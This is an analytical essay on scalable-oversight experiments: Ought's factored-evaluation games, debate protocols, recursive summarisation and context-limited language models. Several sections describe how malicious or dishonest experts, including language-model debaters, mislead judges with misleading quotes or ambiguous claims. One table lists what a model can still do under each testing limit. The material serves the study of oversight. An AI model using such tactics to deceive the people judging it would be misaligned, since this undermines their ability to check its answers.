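In Ought's game, a judge must work out what a Pitchfork reviewer thinks of an album. Two experts who have read the review each propose an answer. One is honest, and the other wants the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge may read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review, and may ask the experts up to six questions. Nobody can lie about what the review says or where in it a quote appears.

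Both experts answer each of the judge's questions, and a different judge, who may also ask questions, chooses between their answers under the same rules. The recursion stops when a judge can choose without asking anything.

In his talk, Stuhlmüller worked through a case about Project Habakkuk, a planned aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp. The top judge must decide whether it could have worked. One expert blames fundamental problems with the approach, while the other says it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both sound reasonable to someone who hasn't read the article. The judge asks for the best argument on one side and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from the same material. Another judge must decide how strong this argument is, and asks whether the programme's makers doubted that it would work at full size. One expert answers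 with a quote about the material being bulletproof, and the other with a quote about how the makers had built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. The last judge can see which quote answers the question without knowing anything else about the project.

The experts' incentives were not fully symmetrical. The malicious expert won by fooling the judge, but Ought just told the honest expert to be accurate and relied on them to do so.

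The limit of 650 characters leaves little room. The question about the album takes about 90 of them. If it counts towards the limit and each expert's answer is 100 characters long, the judge has about 360 left, or 60 for each of six replies. That is enough to state that the critic likes the singing, but not to explain much about why.

### The tree that ran for two months

By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a combined 150-plus hours a week, but Ought still could not say that factored evaluation worked reliably on reading comprehension. Many trees were too big to finish. One extreme case ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments by 22 participants, without producing an answer to the top-level question.

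The rules allow much larger trees. If the top judge and all six judges on the next level use all their questions, there are 6 + 36 = 42 subquestions, although the real tree may have had a different shape. Another full level would bring the total to 258. The reading cap doesn't limit this growth and probably encourages it, since judges who can read less have more to ask.

An unfinished tree gives no evidence about which expert would have won. As in the Mosaic sessions, the reading limit may also have been weaker than it looked, because participants averaged nearly nine assignments each in the same tree.

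Participants also sometimes misread a question or selected the wrong answer by accident. A malicious expert who wins because of such a mistake has not revealed a weakness in the decomposition. Ought's remedy was to give the same subtask to several people and let them vote. If each person independently makes a mistake one time in ten, a majority of three will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. But using three people triples the work in a tree that is already too large.

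Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but participants mostly found methods that suited Pitchfork reviews and the particular rules of the game. Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full time, preferably people who knew some probability and logic. One proposal was that judges should always ask the experts what procedure to use to choose between the answers, and then follow it. Another was that the experts should set out a complete argument in a standard format at the beginning, so that judges only had to check its parts.

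### One branch instead of the whole tree

Ought introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch so that trees would finish. The honest and malicious experts agree to explore a single path down the tree and yield to each other's answers elsewhere. In a tree with six questions per judge and three levels below the top, judges may still ask 18 questions along the path, but only three of these lead to a new judge, while the full tree would need 258 new judges. Each judge still has the same 650 characters.

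Like Ought's earlier use of oracles, yielding saves work because people who know the text settle most of the questions. With yielding, however, each answer has an opponent with a reason to object. The result still depends on how well the experts choose which branches to yield. If the malicious expert yields a branch that the judges would have decided wrongly, the honest expert wins and the method looks better than it is.

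Researchers at OpenAI tried a similar rule in late 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics puzzles in which each player supports an answer with a few claims and then objects to the other player's claims. The players pick one disputed objection, argue about it in the next round, and repeat this until they reach a depth limit. The judge decides the whole debate by its final round. To be conservative, the researchers let the dishonest player choose which objection to pursue, so an honest win couldn't be due to a lucky choice of branch.

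Their players had 250 characters for an entire argument, including the claim it supported, which made it hard to refer to anything precisely. Dishonest players took advantage by deciding what they had meant only after someone challenged them. Suppose a player wants to show that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). They claim that there are three between 0 and 5, counting 2, 3 and 5, and two between 5 and 10, counting 5 and 7. A judge who sees only one of these claims can accept it, because "between" may include the end points, and won't notice that the player has counted 5 twice.

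The OpenAI team responded with cross-examination, which lets a player question an earlier version of the opponent, from before the opponent knew which claim would be attacked, and quote the reply. In the example, the opponent would have to say whether "between" includes 5 and keep to that answer on both halves. Players could also number a passage and refer to it by number to save space, much like the pointers in Ought's designs.

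*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a later theoretical paper, analyses debates in which Alice splits a claim into q subclaims and Bob picks one for her to split again. After d levels, a human judges a single subclaim instead of the roughly q^d needed to check the full tree.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so Alice has misreported at least a sixth of them. Bob picks a paper at random from those she listed as supporting, and his chance of finding a false one is at least:

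```
(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4
```

With three such levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of following false claims to the bottom. Repeating the debate a few hundred times would almost certainly expose Alice, whereas checking the full tree would mean checking 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 claims at the bottom. But if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, one false report is enough to overturn the result, and Bob may have to check all 50. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can win by showing that an argument is this fragile.

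An argument is as fragile as possible if one false step makes it fail. If only one of q steps is false, a random pick has a 1 in q chance of finding it, so over many levels Bob saves nothing compared with checking everything. Ought's experts don't have to pick at random, because they have read the review and should know which answer is wrong. Most Interesting Branch therefore relies more on the experts' knowledge than on the rule that only one branch counts.

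Language-model experiments have given the idea some support. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), having a weaker judge check only the crux of a disagreement between stronger models raised the judge's accuracy by 12.9 per cent on average.

### Forty-nine arguments about films

Ought next had experts write out small arguments in advance, instead of waiting for judges to ask questions. William Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the results in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* in January 2020.

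An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a claim tree, a small argument made of subclaims and supporting quotes. Another expert chose quotes to rebut each step. For false claims, the argument was meant to be convincing and the rebuttals to expose it.

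Each claim had three versions. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the argument had several steps, and each participant saw one of them. Some judged how likely a subclaim was, given its quotes and the rebuttals. Others judged how likely the main claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true.

Ought combined these judgments with a weakest-link rule, which counts a claim as true only if every step in its tree is likely to be valid. The rule suits an overseer who wants to avoid accepting false claims, but mistakenly rejecting a single step is enough to reject a true claim. If judges accept a sound step 90 per cent of the time, they will accept all the steps of a sound four-step tree only about 66 per cent of the time.

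The experts wrote 51 claim trees. Ought analysed the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. Of these, 24 had true claims and 25 had false ones. There were 2,722 judgments in all.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Average steps per tree | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
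| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The counts of accepted claims add up to 51 trees at depths 0 and 1, although Ought says it restricted the analysis to 49, but this discrepancy is too small to change much. More importantly, calling every claim false would have scored 0.51, so even the best result is modest. The method mostly avoided accepting false claims, but it did so by rejecting more than half of the true ones.

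At depth 0, participants saw only the claim, which tested whether they could guess if it was true. They gave both true and false claims a median probability of 50 per cent. When they had to choose, they were right about 20 of the 51, so the claims alone revealed little about whether they were true. The same check would have been useful in the SAT sessions.

Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. For each step, it took a percentile of the participants' ratings and called the step valid if that percentile was above a threshold. For example, if four people rate a step at 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent. Ought searched separately at each depth for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims true.

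This gave the 30th percentile and a threshold of 69 per cent at depth 1, and the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23 per cent at depth 2. With seven or eight ratings per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest rating. A depth-2 tree had about 32 ratings, so one participant's very low rating of a single step could be enough to reject the whole claim, whereas judgments are usually pooled so that individual mistakes cancel out.

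Other settings did worse. At depth 2, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50 per cent gave an accuracy of 0.59, and the median with a threshold of 75 per cent gave 0.55. Ought called the method brittle for this reason. Nobody knows how well the best settings would have done on new claims, but they would probably have done worse than on the claims used to choose them.

Participants also disagreed widely about individual steps, and on average leaned towards believing claims even when they were false. This is a more basic problem than the choice of percentile. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that current oversight methods assume one person can judge each subtask correctly, but experts may keep disagreeing about the subtasks of vague research questions. Splitting a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Ought's experiment with film claims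 can't show whether this was the case, because no judges read the full review under otherwise similar conditions.

The judges' ratings were noisy but somewhat informative. When Ought used the 25th percentile for every step, nine of the false claims had a step rated below 25 per cent, compared with one of the true claims. Judges could sometimes find the bad step without seeing the rest of the argument.

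### What fits into 200 characters

Ought examined the mistakes made under the 25th-percentile rule, with a threshold of 50 per cent, to see why judges went wrong. It found that they had accepted nine false claims (the accuracy figure of 0.59 implies eight) and rejected 12 true ones.

Several of the false claims rested on quotes that were genuine but misleading by themselves. If S is the claim, q the quote and t the full text, Ought describes the pattern like this:

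```
P(S | q)      > 0.6
P(S | q, t)   < 0.1
```

A judge who sees only the quote should think the claim is probably true, while someone who has read the review knows it is almost certainly false. The rebutting expert had to correct the judge's impression with a quote of about 200 characters. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the correction was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

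One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two short quotes, which Ought gives in simplified form: "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees these words will naturally think of teenagers, but the critic meant adults who behave like children.

Ought doesn't name the film, but the quotes match Ignatiy Vishnevetsky's review of *The East*, a 2013 thriller about an anarchist cell. In context, the first quote describes a cliché about activists that he accuses the film of repeating. He never states the characters' ages. He lists the core members of the group in one paragraph, among them a "team medic" known as Doc, and four paragraphs later mentions that Doc is "a Stanford-trained former aid worker". The sentence about Stanford would fit into 200 characters, but a judge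 who saw it alone wouldn't know that Doc belonged to the group. With careful cutting, both passages fit into about 180 characters, but they still establish the age of only one member, and a judge might suppose that the rest were pupils.

A reader of the whole review gets the right impression from many small clues, none of them decisive, and a short quote can't convey that impression. The rebutting expert could have stated it in one sentence, "These people are adults, and one has already had a career", but the rules allowed only quotes. Ought proposed letting rebuttals make claims, each with its own quotes and its own rebuttals. Judges could then check the people one by one within the same 200-character limit, though the tree would be larger.

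The restriction to quotes also caused problems that a higher character limit would not have fixed. One false claim said that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The critic was actually pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. According to the subclaims, he discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading, but none of them linked his excitement to the politics. Judges overlooked the gap, and the rebutting expert couldn't point it out because the review had no sentence they could quote to show that evidence was missing. Ought counted such overlooked gaps as a cause of eight of the nine wrongly accepted claims.

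The limit also made true claims harder to defend. A critic may show that a film is unconventional by describing its scenes for two paragraphs, without ever saying so. In one review, a long paragraph describes how a woman named Ruth encounters a racist at work, a traffic jam and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is favourable to the film, but few of its sentences are favourable on their own. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the 12 wrongly rejected claims. The experts' mistakes in choosing claims and building trees contributed to eight, so the character limit wasn't the only cause.

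Rohin Shah, who summarised the study in the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the malicious side had mostly succeeded with claims that the other side could have rebutted with a larger budget. He advised against reading too much into the low accuracy, since questions with clearer answers might give better results. His point about the budget seems right for claims such as the one about the activists. It is less convincing for the missing evidence in the Chinese example, where more quotes would only have given the judges more to read.

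### When depth can take the credit

Ought wanted to show that accuracy improves as trees get deeper, because only then would there be reason to expect a much deeper tree to handle a whole book. Accuracy rose from 0.55 at depth 0 to 0.65 at depth 1, but a depth-1 tree has a single step, and one judge sees everything in it. The increase therefore shows that quotes help people judge a claim, not that dividing the work helps.

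The remaining increase, from 0.65 to 0.69, would have disappeared if two fewer trees had been correct at depth 2. With about 50 trees, chance alone commonly shifts such figures by six or seven points. Ought did not claim that the two depths differed.

Even a larger difference would have been hard to interpret, because the judges didn't all have the same reading limit. A depth-1 judge saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 of rebuttals. At depth 2, a judge who had to decide whether the subclaims supported the main claim saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals. Some of the extra characters were standard wording that carried no information, so these judges' advantage was real but smaller than 200 characters.

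Let A(d, c) be the accuracy of a tree of depth d whose judges may read c characters each. To keep things simple, suppose that every depth-2 judge had the higher limit. The difference that the study measured then has two parts:

```
A(2, 600) − A(1, 400)
    = [A(2, 600) − A(2, 400)]     effect of reading more
    + [A(2, 400) − A(1, 400)]     effect of the extra level
```

The study gives only the combined effect of the extra characters and the extra level. If reading 200 more characters was worth four points by itself, the extra level contributed nothing. The effect of the extra reading is sure to disappear only if both groups of judges have the same limit, so an experimenter must give every node the same budget at every depth before crediting an improvement to depth. Otherwise, an experimenter could improve a tree's results by letting the judges at depth 2 read 5,000 characters, even though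 each judge could then read a whole review and would not need the tree.

The total amount of reading may still grow, because a deeper tree has more nodes and is meant to let more judges each read a little. But the extra judges can also help simply because there are more of them. A depth-2 tree had about 32 ratings, compared with seven at depth 1, which gave it many more chances to catch a false claim. Collecting 32 ratings for each depth-1 tree as well would have been a useful control. If those trees had then done as well as the depth-2 trees, the gain would have come from asking more people.

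Depth 2 had another advantage because Ought had told its experts to write claims that a depth-2 tree would support best, and the same person usually had to think of the claim and its argument together. Many participants also judged several steps of one tree and so saw more than the limit allowed, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded people who said they had seen too much. Despite these advantages, depth 2 didn't clearly beat depth 1, which is mild evidence that the second level added little for claims this simple.

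Ought planned to control the context better and to try longer texts. Evans (2020) announced the study in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented that the results didn't seem very conclusive and that he could find no further updates. Ought went on to build Elicit, a research assistant it describes as an implementation of factored cognition.

Other researchers also used an artificial gap between experts and judges, usually with one judge who reads a whole debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used questions about long stories and allowed 750 characters per turn, with 250 characters of quotes. Each round could reveal at most 1.8 per cent of a story on average. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, which prevented the leakage that Ought had encountered. Judges did significantly better with two opposing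 human debaters than with a single human adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) set the same reading limit for judges whether they read a debate or a single adviser's arguments. In each of three rounds, two language-model debaters had 150 words each, while a single adviser had 300, so both transcripts came to at most 900 words. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after reading one adviser's arguments and 60 per cent without any help. The ten-point gap between debate and adviser therefore can't be due to debate judges having more text. But a single judge read the whole transcript, and 900 words is about the length of an entire film review in Ought's study, so the result is weak evidence about judges who each see 400 characters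 of an argument.

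## Language models held to a context limit

The judges in these experiments could have read the whole text if the rules had allowed it, but GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could not fit a whole novel in its context window. This window, the most text it could process at once, was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, including its own output. OpenAI wanted to use it to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words.

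In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues used a program to cut each book into about 200 passages. A language model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. Most steps shortened the text by a factor of five to ten.

| Level | What the model reads | Longest summary |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, about 200 per book | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
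| First level above, about 20 per book | 10 to 13 passage summaries | 192 tokens |
| Higher levels | Two to eight summaries from the level below | 384 tokens |

Trees usually had three levels above the passages. Thirteen summaries of 128 tokens and a new one of 192 take up 1,856 of the 2,048 tokens, so the window left little room for more branching. Each call also received as many earlier summaries from its own level as would fit, to keep the story coherent. The call that wrote the final summary received none of the book's text.

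The people who trained the model also had limited context. They wrote example summaries and chose the better of two model summaries, judging each only against the text the model had seen. Reading a passage took them 2.5 minutes, and comparing two summaries took 1.5 minutes. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, over 50 times as long as a single task within the tree. The isolation was imperfect as well, because labellers usually did all the opening passages of a book in one sitting and so had more context than the model did.

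For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote a summary of it and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15 per cent got a 5. On average, the human summaries were clearly better. The model's summaries often read like lists of events. Its whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes at each level carry over into the level above.

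Some mistakes occurred because the model saw only part of the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand. The model reported a proposal of marriage, although the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance. A labeller who judged the summary against the same passage could easily have accepted it. Wu and colleagues expected similar trouble with detective stories, where a detail may become important only 200 pages later, and with a growing resentment that would be left out of chapter summaries. They would have liked labellers and models to consult the original text at higher levels, but the context window was too small.

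Because a fixed rule did all the dividing, this study tested whether workers can combine small pieces, but not whether they can decide what the pieces should be.

### Enforcing a limit that the model no longer has

The context window of OpenAI's models doubled with each generation from GPT-2, which had 1,024 tokens, to GPT-4. It then jumped to about 100,000 with GPT-4 Turbo, and leading models now accept more than a million, according to Sandlund's short history. Wu and colleagues' 200 passages come to about 120,000 tokens, so a current model can read the entire book in one call with most of its window unused, and experimenters who want to limit workers' context now have to set the limit themselves.

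The program that runs the experiment has to build each worker's context, because instructions alone don't enforce the limit, as Sandlund's untrained models showed. The program starts every call with an empty context, adds only the subtask and whatever text the rules allow, and passes back only the final answer. In Sandlund's system, the worker puts its answer in a marked box, and the parent sees nothing else the worker wrote. But each worker gets the same general instructions and background on the task, so even these workers know more than their subquestion.

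*Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, describes several further caps, each of which leaves something open.

| Limit | What it counts | What a model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Everything the model reads and writes during the run, or only what it writes | Read the whole text in one call |
| Messages | All messages in one conversation | Write very long messages |
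| Turns | Calls to the model | Use several tools in one turn |
| Clock time | Seconds since the start | Write more on faster hardware |
| Working time | Clock time minus waiting | Run several copies at once |
| Cost | Dollars | Read more by using a cheaper model |

To limit how much a worker can read at once, the experimenter has to cap the size of each call. A cap on total tokens is easy to mistake for such a limit, but it is closer to Ought's call budget. Suppose a conversation grows by 10,000 tokens per turn, and the model rereads all of it each time. It reads 10,000 tokens on the first turn, 20,000 on the second and 100,000 on the tenth, for a total of 550,000. A total cap of 500,000 would stop it during the tenth turn, although it never reads more than 100,000 tokens at once. The same cap would let another model read a 400,000-token document in a single call.

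Inspect can also nest token limits. If a run has a limit of 500,000 tokens and a block of work within it has a limit of 200,000, every token used in that block counts towards both. When an agent that a model has called as a tool reaches its limit, the model gets a message saying so and carries on. When the whole run reaches its limit, it ends, and Inspect scores whatever answer exists, nearly always as incorrect. A tree that grows too large therefore counts as a failure, whereas Ought's unfinished trees gave no result.

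Clock time can be much longer than working time, which excludes periods when the run is only waiting, such as for a free connection to the model, to retry a request the provider has refused, or for a person to approve an action. A model that works for eight minutes and spends 20 in queues has used 28 minutes of clock time, so a 15-minute clock limit would have stopped it for reasons unrelated to the task. Excluding the waiting gives a model no advantage, since it does no thinking in the meantime.

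Working time accumulates whenever any part of a run is working, so ten copies that work side by side for a minute use one minute, while ten that work in turn for a minute each use ten. A working-time limit therefore does little to restrain a tree that works in parallel, and the experimenter also needs a cap on tokens or turns. The measure can also miss work that continues in the background, so UK AISI recommends adding a clock limit, and gives the example of ten minutes' work within 30 minutes of clock time.

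Depth is simpler to enforce than any of these, because the program can withhold the tool for delegating from workers at the lowest level.

### Windows that shrink with the task

A model's answers may become poor long before its context window is full, a decline researchers call "context rot". In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) distinguish the hard context window, beyond which the model can't accept input, from the effective context window, beyond which its answers become unacceptably poor.

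How early a model's performance declines as the text gets longer depends on the task. Sandlund tested GPT-5.4, which had room for a million tokens. It scored 0.954 at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens on RULER, where most tasks involve finding a few items in a long text. Its score fell from 0.718 to 0.479 over the same range on OOLONG-synth, whose questions concern the whole text.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, explain such differences by how the work grows with the length of the text. Finding one phrase takes about the same amount of reasoning in a long text as in a short one. If the text doubles in length, counting entries of a certain kind takes twice as much reasoning. Listing all pairs of entries that meet some condition takes about four times as much, because 1,000 entries form 499,500 pairs and 2,000 entries form nearly two million.

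GPT-5 could take in 272,000 tokens, but it scored 0.1 out of 100 on a task that involved listing pairs when the text was 32,000 tokens long. The length of the answer may also have lowered the score, because the list of pairs can be too long for a model to write in one response.

Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) model the decline mathematically in *Planning with Transformers*. A planner that rereads everything it has written accumulates irrelevant text, and they prove that, under their assumptions, its chance of an error at each step rises until it does no better than picking a word at random. If a program shows the planner only the block of memory it needs for the current step, the chance of an error stays constant.

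A constant chance still isn't harmless over a long plan. If a step goes wrong with probability ε, and the planner recovers from a mistake with probability at most c, then in the long run it is in the wrong state at least this often:

```
ε / (c + ε)
```

With ε = 0.1 per cent and c = 0.9 per cent, that is 10 per cent of the time. If the planner can never recover, it is certain to fail eventually. Small contexts can keep individual steps reliable, but long chains of steps still need a way to correct mistakes.

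A tree may therefore beat a model with the whole text in view simply because its workers stay within their effective windows. In *DISCO*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave each worker a fixed piece of 4,096 tokens. A separate model, which never saw the text, planned the questions and combined the replies for up to ten rounds. On RULER's questions, this system scored 77.6 per cent at 256,000 tokens and 78.4 per cent at a million, a length that requires about 244 workers.

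The advantage was less consistent on texts short enough for one model to read. On documents of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens from LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions, the tree scored 34.4 per cent when Qwen3-8B controlled it, compared with 28.8 per cent for the same model reading the documents alone. With the larger Qwen3-14B, the tree scored 41.8 per cent and the model alone 42.3. The larger model seems to have processed the full documents well enough that dividing the text brought no benefit.

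### Recursive Language Models

Zhang and colleagues' system stores the text as a variable in a Python environment, where the top-level model can run code and see what the code prints. The model starts with only the question, the length of the text and instructions for accessing it. It can then print a short extract, search for a word, cut the text into pieces and send any piece to another model. Like Ought's pointers, the variable lets the model pass on text that it hasn't read.

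Suppose the text is a list of thousands of questions and the model has to find out how many of them ask about a place. It might write something like this:

```
total = 0
for piece in split(text, 100):
    total = total + ask_model("How many of these ask about a place?", piece)
```

The model has written only three lines, but the program makes 100 calls and adds up the replies. In many earlier systems, a model had to write out every subtask in words, so how much it could write limited how many subtasks it could assign. The program also stores intermediate results in variables, and it can do the same with the final answer, which can be longer than any context window.

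The first tests mostly allowed one level of delegation. The 2026 version of the paper reports results for depths 0 to 3. At depth 0, the model has the stored text and can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models. At greater depths, the models it calls get their own environments and can delegate again. GPT-5 was the top-level model, and the smaller GPT-5-mini was used below it.

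| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Research questions on 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Counting and sorting entries (OOLONG) | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Finding pairs of entries (OOLONG-Pairs) | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

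Most of the improvement on the first two tasks comes at depth 0, where the model delegates nothing and just searches the text with code and reads the relevant parts. An ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file scored even higher on the research questions, at 94.0.

Delegation helped on OOLONG, where answering requires understanding almost every entry. Without other models to call, GPT-5 had to rely on code and did worse than it had by reading the text directly. One level of delegation raised its score from 36 to 56. Two further levels added only two points, or one question out of 50. On the pairs task, each additional level raised the score, but the gains between 58.0 and 76.0 are uncertain because there were only 20 questions.

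Greater depth helped the open model Qwen3-Coder less. Its score rose from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.7 at depth 3 on the research questions, but fell from 48.0 to 32.0 on OOLONG and from 56.0 to 44.0 on code. Zhang and colleagues found that it often made syntax errors in its programs, and when the models below it also have to write programs, they can make the same kind of error. Smaller models had even more trouble. When Chen and colleagues ran the system with Qwen3-8B, it scored 9.8 per cent on LongBench v2, compared with 30.6 per cent when the same model read the text directly.

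Costs were moderate on average but varied widely between runs. A question on the pairs task cost $0.16 with GPT-5 alone and $0.39 at depth 3. A research question cost $0.99 at depth 1, while having GPT-5-mini read all 1,000 documents would have cost $1.50 to $2.75, so the system must have skipped much of the text. OOLONG questions at depth 2 cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25, which means a few runs were very expensive. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls on simple tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. Running times are a poor measure of the method because the program made its calls one after another.

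The system does not hold its workers to a tight limit. GPT-5 was told that each model it called could handle about 500,000 characters, and was encouraged to use that capacity. The full text of the pairs task fits into one such call. The top-level model could also read the text itself by printing extracts. With a window of 272,000 tokens, it could read about 54 extracts of 5,000 tokens each before the window was full.

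These results are good evidence that models do better when they divide such texts, but weaker evidence that workers could succeed without ever seeing the whole text. Later users have kept a similar arrangement. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026) describes a version with one level of delegation, printed output cut off at about 20,000 characters, and the same capacity of 500,000 characters per call.

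Zhang and colleagues also tested LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of short problems that are hard to reason through and whose steps depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent alone and 50.6 per cent with the recursive system at depth 1, but the results varied widely by subject. Its score rose from 36.6 to 93.0 in chess, probably because a program can solve much of a chess problem, but fell from 26.0 to 5.6 in mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 in computer science. When the researchers added hints on how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6, with 32.0 in mathematics and 46.0 in computer science. This suggests that the model could use a good division in these two subjects but didn't reliably find one by itself.

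### Separate contexts and a single summary

A model with a full context can summarise its work, discard the rest and continue without delegating. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) compares this with a system in which the model can call a fresh copy of itself. The program stores the parent's context while the copy works. When the copy returns an answer, the program discards the copy's reasoning, adds the answer to the parent's context and lets the parent continue.

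Let S be the number of tokens that one context can hold. A model that keeps summarising can work for a very long time, but it never has more than S tokens of memory. In a chain of calls 100 levels deep, the stored contexts can hold up to 100 × S tokens between them, although each call sees at most S. Yang and colleagues prove how much this extra memory is worth:

| Arrangement | Problems it can solve |
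|---|---|
| One context with summaries | Those that need memory proportional to S |
| Copies, with a fixed maximum depth | The same |
| Copies, with depth that can grow with the problem | Those that need time exponential in S |

If the depth is fixed, for example at five, the total memory is only a fixed multiple of S, so in this theoretical sense the copies can do no more than a good summary could. If the depth can grow, the copies can solve every problem in the last row, and most theorists believe that many of these problems can't be solved with summaries. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* reached a similar conclusion for workers who each have only polynomial time.

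The theorem offers limited help with long documents because it assumes that S is at least as large as the input, so every context has room for the whole problem. It also counts everything a call stores, including variables like those in Zhang and colleagues' Python environment, even if the model never reads them. The depth it requires may be exponential, and the total work can grow enormously when different branches repeat the same subproblem. The theorem establishes that some model could carry out the procedure, but it doesn't show that training will produce one.

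Yang and colleagues trained two models to see whether this works in practice. In the first experiment, the model had to decide whether a set of logical conditions could all be true at once. It assumed that one variable was true and called a copy of itself to solve the simpler problem that remained. If the copy returned "No", it tried again with the variable set to false. After training on records of this procedure, a model with three billion parameters solved 98 per cent of easy problems, 95 per cent of medium ones and 64 per cent of hard ones, which it had not seen in training. The best of the much larger models in the comparison scored 88.0, 64.8 and 52.9 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

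This comparison favours the small model, since the others had no training on the procedure. The workers could also see the whole task, because every context began with the original problem.

The second experiment gives a fairer comparison, since all the models had the same size and learned from the same records. Each model had to follow an exact search to work out which player could force a win from a position in 4 × 4 Go. Yang and colleagues counted a result as correct only if the model reproduced the whole search.

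| Method | Positions like those in training | Positions that need longer searches | Most tokens in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 |
| One context with summaries | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
| Fresh copies | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

The method did best on both sets even though no copy had more than 54 tokens in its context. But it failed on more than 60% of the longer searches, and an exact solver had supplied the division into subproblems. Like Elkins's experiment with Affable, this result shows that small workers can follow a procedure they did not find themselves.

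### What a summary must keep

Yang and colleagues' result concerns the memory available during a computation. Tirmazi and colleagues ask how long a summary must be if the model will later need it to answer questions it doesn't know yet. They prove that the minimum length equals the length of the shortest message that works in an established problem in communication theory. In that problem, Alice has some data and can send Bob only one message. Bob then gets a question about the data and must answer it well enough from the message alone.

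They tested a real system on a case where this minimum is known. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and told it to summarise the list and that later questions would only be about whether particular addresses were on it. The summaries came to about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address, and described only the kinds of sites in the list. The model answered 50 to 56 per cent of the questions wrongly when it could see only the summary, no better than guessing, and 2 per cent wrongly when it could see the full list.

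A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this purpose, would have been wrong about a third of the time with the same number of bits. So the model wrote a poor summary, but even a perfect one of that length would have led to many mistakes.

A tree of subquestions avoids this problem because workers know the question before they read, so they don't have to guess what will matter later. About 70 workers could each take 7,000 tokens of the list, look for one particular address and reply "yes" or "no". But they must read the entire list again for each new question, and 200 questions would require them to read 100 million tokens. Summaries require less reading if many questions will follow and the writer can predict roughly what they will be about.

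Wu and colleagues' model had to summarise each passage before knowing which details would matter later in the book. The agents in Liu's experiment had the same problem when they left notes for their successors. Tirmazi and colleagues also prove that keeping selected items from the original can take more room than writing a new message. Ought limited its experts to selecting from the original when it let them rebut a claim only with quotes.

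### Training a model to divide its work

Sandlund's untrained models made poor use of copies of themselves, and he attributes this to their training. They had learned to continue text and to carry out tasks as agents, but not to split a document among several readers. This is less of a problem in Zhang and colleagues' system because it lets models write programs, which they have been trained to do extensively.

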